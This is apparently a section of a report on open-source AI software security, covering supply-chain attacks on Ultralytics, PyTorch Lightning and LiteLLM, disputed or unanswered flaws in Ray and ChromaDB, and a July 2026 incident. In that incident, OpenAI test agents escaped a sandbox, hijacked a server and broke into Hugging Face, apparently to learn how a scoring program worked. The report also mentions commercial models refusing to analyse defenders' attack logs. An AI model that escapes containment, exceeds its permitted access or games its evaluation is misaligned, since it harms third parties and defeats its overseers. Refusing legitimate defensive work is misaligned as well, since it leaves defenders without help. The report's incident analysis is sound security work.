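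For these reasons, shared and in-house work mostly support each other, but paid early access to fixes could weaken that support. A bank that can buy a private fix has less reason than the large users in Varian's model to fund the project or let its engineers contribute, even if the seller later publishes the fix. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how companies' contributions changed after they subscribed with changes at similar companies that did not subscribe. If subscribers' contributions fell by more than the vendor's upstream work rose, the service would be replacing community maintenance.

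## What security incidents show

The advice to install updates quickly is sound only if the updates are safe. If attackers tamper with an update, the users who install it soonest are harmed first. Between December 2024 and April 2026, attackers did this to updates of three widely used AI libraries.

### Ultralytics and PyTorch Lightning

Ultralytics is a computer vision library with almost 60 million downloads. On 4 December 2024, attackers published a version of it on PyPI that downloaded cryptocurrency mining software, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). Users reported the problem. Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024) reports that the code on GitHub did not match the code on PyPI, and that one user saw processor use jump to 100%.

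The first malicious version of Ultralytics remained on PyPI for about 12 hours. Three and a half hours after it was removed, another appeared and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December, the attackers published two more, one of which was available for about eight hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

The attackers got in through the automated process that builds each release. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), they tampered with stored files that this process reused, so the malicious code entered the package during the build. Reading the project's source code alone would not have revealed it. Somebody had already reported the weakness in the build process, but it was not successfully repaired.

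PyPI's staff could trace the attack because Ultralytics used a publishing method that leaves a public record of where each package came from. Investigators could see from these records that the first two malicious versions had come through the project's own build process, so they knew where to look. The last two had no such record because the attackers had published them directly with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

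An installer that rejected packages without the expected record would therefore have blocked the last two versions but accepted the first two. The records were still useful, and Ultralytics got them for free. The Sovereign Tech Fund and Google paid Trail of Bits to work on the record system, while Alpha-Omega and Amazon Web Services each sponsored a security specialist for Python or PyPI.

PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, suffered a similar attack on 30 April 2026. Attackers published two malicious versions 13 minutes apart, according to Security Boulevard's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning Packages Found on PyPI* (2026). The malicious code ran whenever a program loaded the library. It stole developers' passwords and access tokens, then used the tokens to publish infected versions of other projects. As NewMaxx reports in *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (2026),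 three security companies confirmed the attack the same day, and PyPI blocked all installations of the library while it investigated.

The maintainers also published an advisory that day, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces. They told users to return to version 2.6.1, rebuild affected machines and replace every password or token that the code might have reached. They replaced their own release credentials too. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the malicious releases to a compromised publisher account, but the maintainers were still investigating the cause on 12 May.

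Removing a malicious package protects only people who have not yet installed it. Everyone else has to replace their stolen credentials, and the maintainers cannot do that for them.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call language models from many providers. In March 2026, attackers apparently reached it through Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. Integrity360 and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* both describe the attack this way.

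| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An automated AI bot steals a privileged access token from Trivy's code repository |
| 19 March | Attackers use remaining access to distribute a version of Trivy that steals credentials |
| 24 March, 10:39 UTC | They publish a malicious version of LiteLLM |
| 24 March, about 13:38 UTC | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |

LiteLLM's build process always used the latest version of Trivy and held the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The altered scanner could read that token, and the attackers used it to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

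The evidence for this link is good but not conclusive. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes a notice in which LiteLLM's maintainers said they "believe" the attack came through Trivy. Google's open-source security team states this as fact in OSV's *MAL-2026-2144*, and Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) also trace the attack to Trivy in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. These accounts may rely on some of the same evidence. How the attackers still had access is less certain. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), Aqua had tried to replace its stolen credentials after the first breach but had missed some or exposed new ones.

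People reported the malicious versions in LiteLLM's public issue tracker. Coopersmith (2026) passed the warning to a security mailing list the same day in a post titled *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. OpenSSF's automated package analysis also identified one of the versions as malicious. LiteLLM's maintainers paused new releases while they reviewed their build process.

Three hours was long enough to do considerable harm. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, or an average of 425,000 every three hours. Many of those would have been older, safe versions, so the number of victims was probably much smaller. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified the exact version of every package.

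A scanner with access to a publishing token is dangerous because it runs automatically and developers trust it. LiteLLM could have kept the token out of the scanning job and pinned Trivy, its scanner, to a specific version, neither of which would have made the scanner worse at finding flaws.

A user who waited a week before installing any new release would have avoided all the malicious versions of Ultralytics, Lightning and LiteLLM. But waiting would also delay fixes for ordinary flaws by a week. A company could make an exception for announced security fixes after checking the announcement with the maintainers, since attackers can label a malicious release as urgent. Waiting also relies on others to find the problem. The Ultralytics users who noticed high processor use had already installed the package, so if every user waited, the community would depend more on automated checks and on companies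 that examine new packages.

### Ray's disputed flaw

Sometimes outsiders find a flaw in time and the maintainers decline to change anything. Ray, an open-source framework developed mainly by Anyscale, spreads AI work over many machines. It accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it over the network, without requiring a password. In 2023, this behaviour received the vulnerability identifier CVE-2023-48022.

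Anyscale disputed that Ray's lack of a password check was a vulnerability. The company replied that this was a deliberate design choice and that Ray was meant to run only on strictly controlled networks. It did fix four other flaws that became public at about the same time.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using a flaw in Ray to break into exposed systems for about seven months, and had used some of them to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that many scanners had not warned users about the flaw because its CVE was marked as disputed. Anyscale then released a tool to help operators check whether their systems were open to the internet.

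Anyscale's position was reasonable for operators who read and followed the documentation, but it didn't protect those who hadn't. The company could have reduced the danger by making Ray refuse outside connections unless an operator set a password. Users should hear about a danger even when there is a dispute over whether the behaviour is a flaw. Scanners could show disputed CVEs alongside the maintainer's reply.

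### ChromaDB's unanswered reports

ChromaDB is an open-source database that AI applications use to find passages with similar meanings. In *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026), the security company HiddenLayer describes a flaw in ChromaDB's Python server. The server checks a user's password only after loading a model the user specifies. Someone without a password can therefore specify a malicious model, and its code runs before the server rejects the request.

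Tonglet lists four attempts to reach Chroma, the company behind the database.

| Date in 2026 | What HiddenLayer did |
|---|---|
| 17 February | Reported the flaw through the route on Chroma's security page |
| 24 February | Tried other Chroma email addresses |
| 5 March | Tried through IT-ISAC, an industry group for sharing security information |
| 16 April | Tried all the earlier routes again, and social media |
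| 18 May | Published the flaw |

HiddenLayer waited exactly 90 days, the customary limit. SecurityWeek reports that Chroma did not respond, and that an independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, said they had also received no answer after reporting the flaw in November 2025. The security company Hadrian attributes the November report to HiddenLayer, but HiddenLayer says it first contacted Chroma in February. Neither HiddenLayer nor SecurityWeek explains why Chroma didn't respond, and it is unclear whether the company saw the messages.

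HiddenLayer also assigned the CVE number and the maximum severity score of 10, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026). HiddenLayer gains from the publicity because it sells tools for scanning models and recommends such scanning in its article. But anyone can check the order of the two steps in ChromaDB's public code.

The number of vulnerable servers is less clear. HiddenLayer found that 73% of the ChromaDB servers it could see on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later. Only the Python server has the flaw, and Chroma's default server is written in Rust, so the vulnerable share is at most 73% and probably lower. SecurityWeek describes the full 73% as affected.

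Anyscale defended Ray's behaviour as intended, but Chroma could not easily do the same here because its documentation describes the request as requiring a password. The fix also looks simple. HiddenLayer advised moving the password check ahead of the loading step and removing the settings that let users run a model's code. Anyone could make those changes in a private copy, but most users would get them only if Chroma released them. Hadrian reported that version 1.5.9 was still vulnerable.

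Publishing the flaw without a fix showed attackers how to exploit it, but it also gave operators a chance to switch to the Rust server or restrict access to the Python one. After three months of silence, publishing was probably the better choice. Waiting longer would have protected users only if Chroma had been working on a fix and nobody else had found the flaw, but Azraelxuemo had apparently already found it.

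### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and put the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

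| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a test in which agents are misusing an internal package server; they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
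| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face detected the attack, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI realized this only when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the missed warnings. OpenAI had the staff, the logs and an early alert, but failed to act on what it had found.

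Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the attackers' entry to two flaws in how the company processed user-uploaded datasets, which allowed a malicious dataset to run code on its machines. The attackers then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower.

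OpenAI's later report shows that the intrusion went further than first announced. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed merging the change into the main code, but the change was never released. This is consistent with Hugging Face's statement that its published packages were clean, though readers of that statement could not have known how close the attackers had come to the packages.

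The damage to customers seems to have been limited. Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the attackers accessed was five datasets (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). All five appeared to concern the security tests that the agents were taking.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to a test. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a more specific explanation. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the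 answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Wijk and colleagues had better evidence on motive than Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did on its systems. But they spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's response or check the claims in its report, so their findings support OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour more than its account of what its staff knew.

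Later in July, OpenAI also had trouble with an ordinary flaw in open-source software. Agents found that one of its machines ran a version of the Linux kernel with a recently published vulnerability, and they adapted public attack code to take control of the machine. Despite its considerable resources, OpenAI had not protected every machine against the published flaw.

### What GLM 5.2 did and did not do

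After discovering the intrusion, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. Commercial models refused to examine them because they contained real attack commands, so the company used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to help reconstruct the sequence of events, identify which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face, the work took hours instead of the usual days.

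Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, it also did not have to send stolen credentials to another company. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from controlling a capable model themselves.

Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 only with analysing the attack, but some members of the Open Secure AI Alliance made broader claims. NVIDIA wrote that Hugging Face used the model to analyse the attack and "contain the intrusion". Red Hat credited open-weight models with driving the "mitigations and protections". Knowing which credentials the attackers had touched probably helped Hugging Face's staff decide which to replace, but the company lists the repairs separately and does not attribute them to the model. It also used language models to detect the attack, but does not name them.

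Openness did not prevent the attack either. The agents got in through flaws in Hugging Face's service, which the company's staff had to repair. Red Hat is right that proprietary models carried out the attack, but OpenAI had deliberately disabled some of their safeguards, so the case does not show that proprietary models are more dangerous in normal use.

A commercial provider could have solved the problem of refusals by giving verified security teams access to a model with fewer restrictions, but Hugging Face would still have had to send credentials outside the company. Hugging Face stated that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to prepare their own model before an attack.

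The case also provides little evidence about community maintenance. GLM 5.2 was useful because Hugging Face could download and run it, which would have been true even if a single company had written all of its code and accepted no outside contributions.

### BadHost as a counterexample

Attacks get more attention than flaws that maintainers repair in time. BadHost, the password bypass in vLLM, was one such flaw, and both Starlette's maintainer and vLLM's developers released fixes. CISA recorded that attack code existed but did not list BadHost among the flaws that attackers are known to be using.

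BadHost and the ChromaDB flaw both let outsiders get past a password check in popular open-source AI software, and outside specialists found both. Starlette's busy maintainer fixed BadHost, but HiddenLayer could not get an answer from Chroma about the ChromaDB flaw.

No attacks using BadHost are known, but some may have gone unnoticed, because an attacker might have left only ordinary-looking requests in a server's logs. The fix protected only the operators who installed it. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites a study in which half of the known flaws in third-party components were still unrepaired after 358 days. If the same share of the remaining flaws were repaired each day, 84% would be left after 90 days. Operators probably respond faster to a critical, widely publicized flaw like BadHost.

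### What individual cases can and cannot establish

An incident can show that an attack is possible and how it happens. The LiteLLM attack makes it plausible that a security scanner can give attackers the means to publish a malicious package, and the Ultralytics attack shows that a package can be malicious even when its source code and publishing record look right. Developers can use these lessons to change their build processes even if they don't know how common such attacks are.

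One counterexample is also enough to disprove a claim that something always or never happens. The ChromaDB case shows that a popular open-source project does not always repair a serious flaw after outsiders report it. BadHost shows that volunteers can repair such a flaw, and OpenAI's missed alerts show that a well-funded company does not always stop an attack on its own systems. Few people hold such absolute views, though, and most arguments about community maintenance are about what usually happens.

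Published cases are poor evidence of what usually happens because people choose which ones to write about. Suppose developers of AI software deal with 1,000 serious flaws in a year, and attackers exploit 50 of them before they are fixed. If writers describe 40 of those 50 flaws but only 20 of the other 950, two-thirds of the published cases will be flaws that were exploited before they were fixed, although only 5% of all the flaws were.

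Detection times have a similar bias because they only cover attacks that somebody noticed. In the documented intervals, the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM each lasted between one and about 12 hours. A cryptocurrency miner is easy to notice because it slows the machine down, but a program that copies a single password could last for months before anyone found it and included it in the average.

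Counting incidents would also be unfair to open-source projects, because they often discuss their problems in public. OpenAI might never have revealed that its agents had taken over an internal server in late June if the later attack had not hit another company. Similar incidents at other companies may still be secret.

To estimate how often community maintenance fails or succeeds, researchers would have to choose a group of projects in advance and record every attack and timely repair over a fixed period, including the months when nothing happened. They would need the same records from companies to tell whether community maintenance works better than in-house security.
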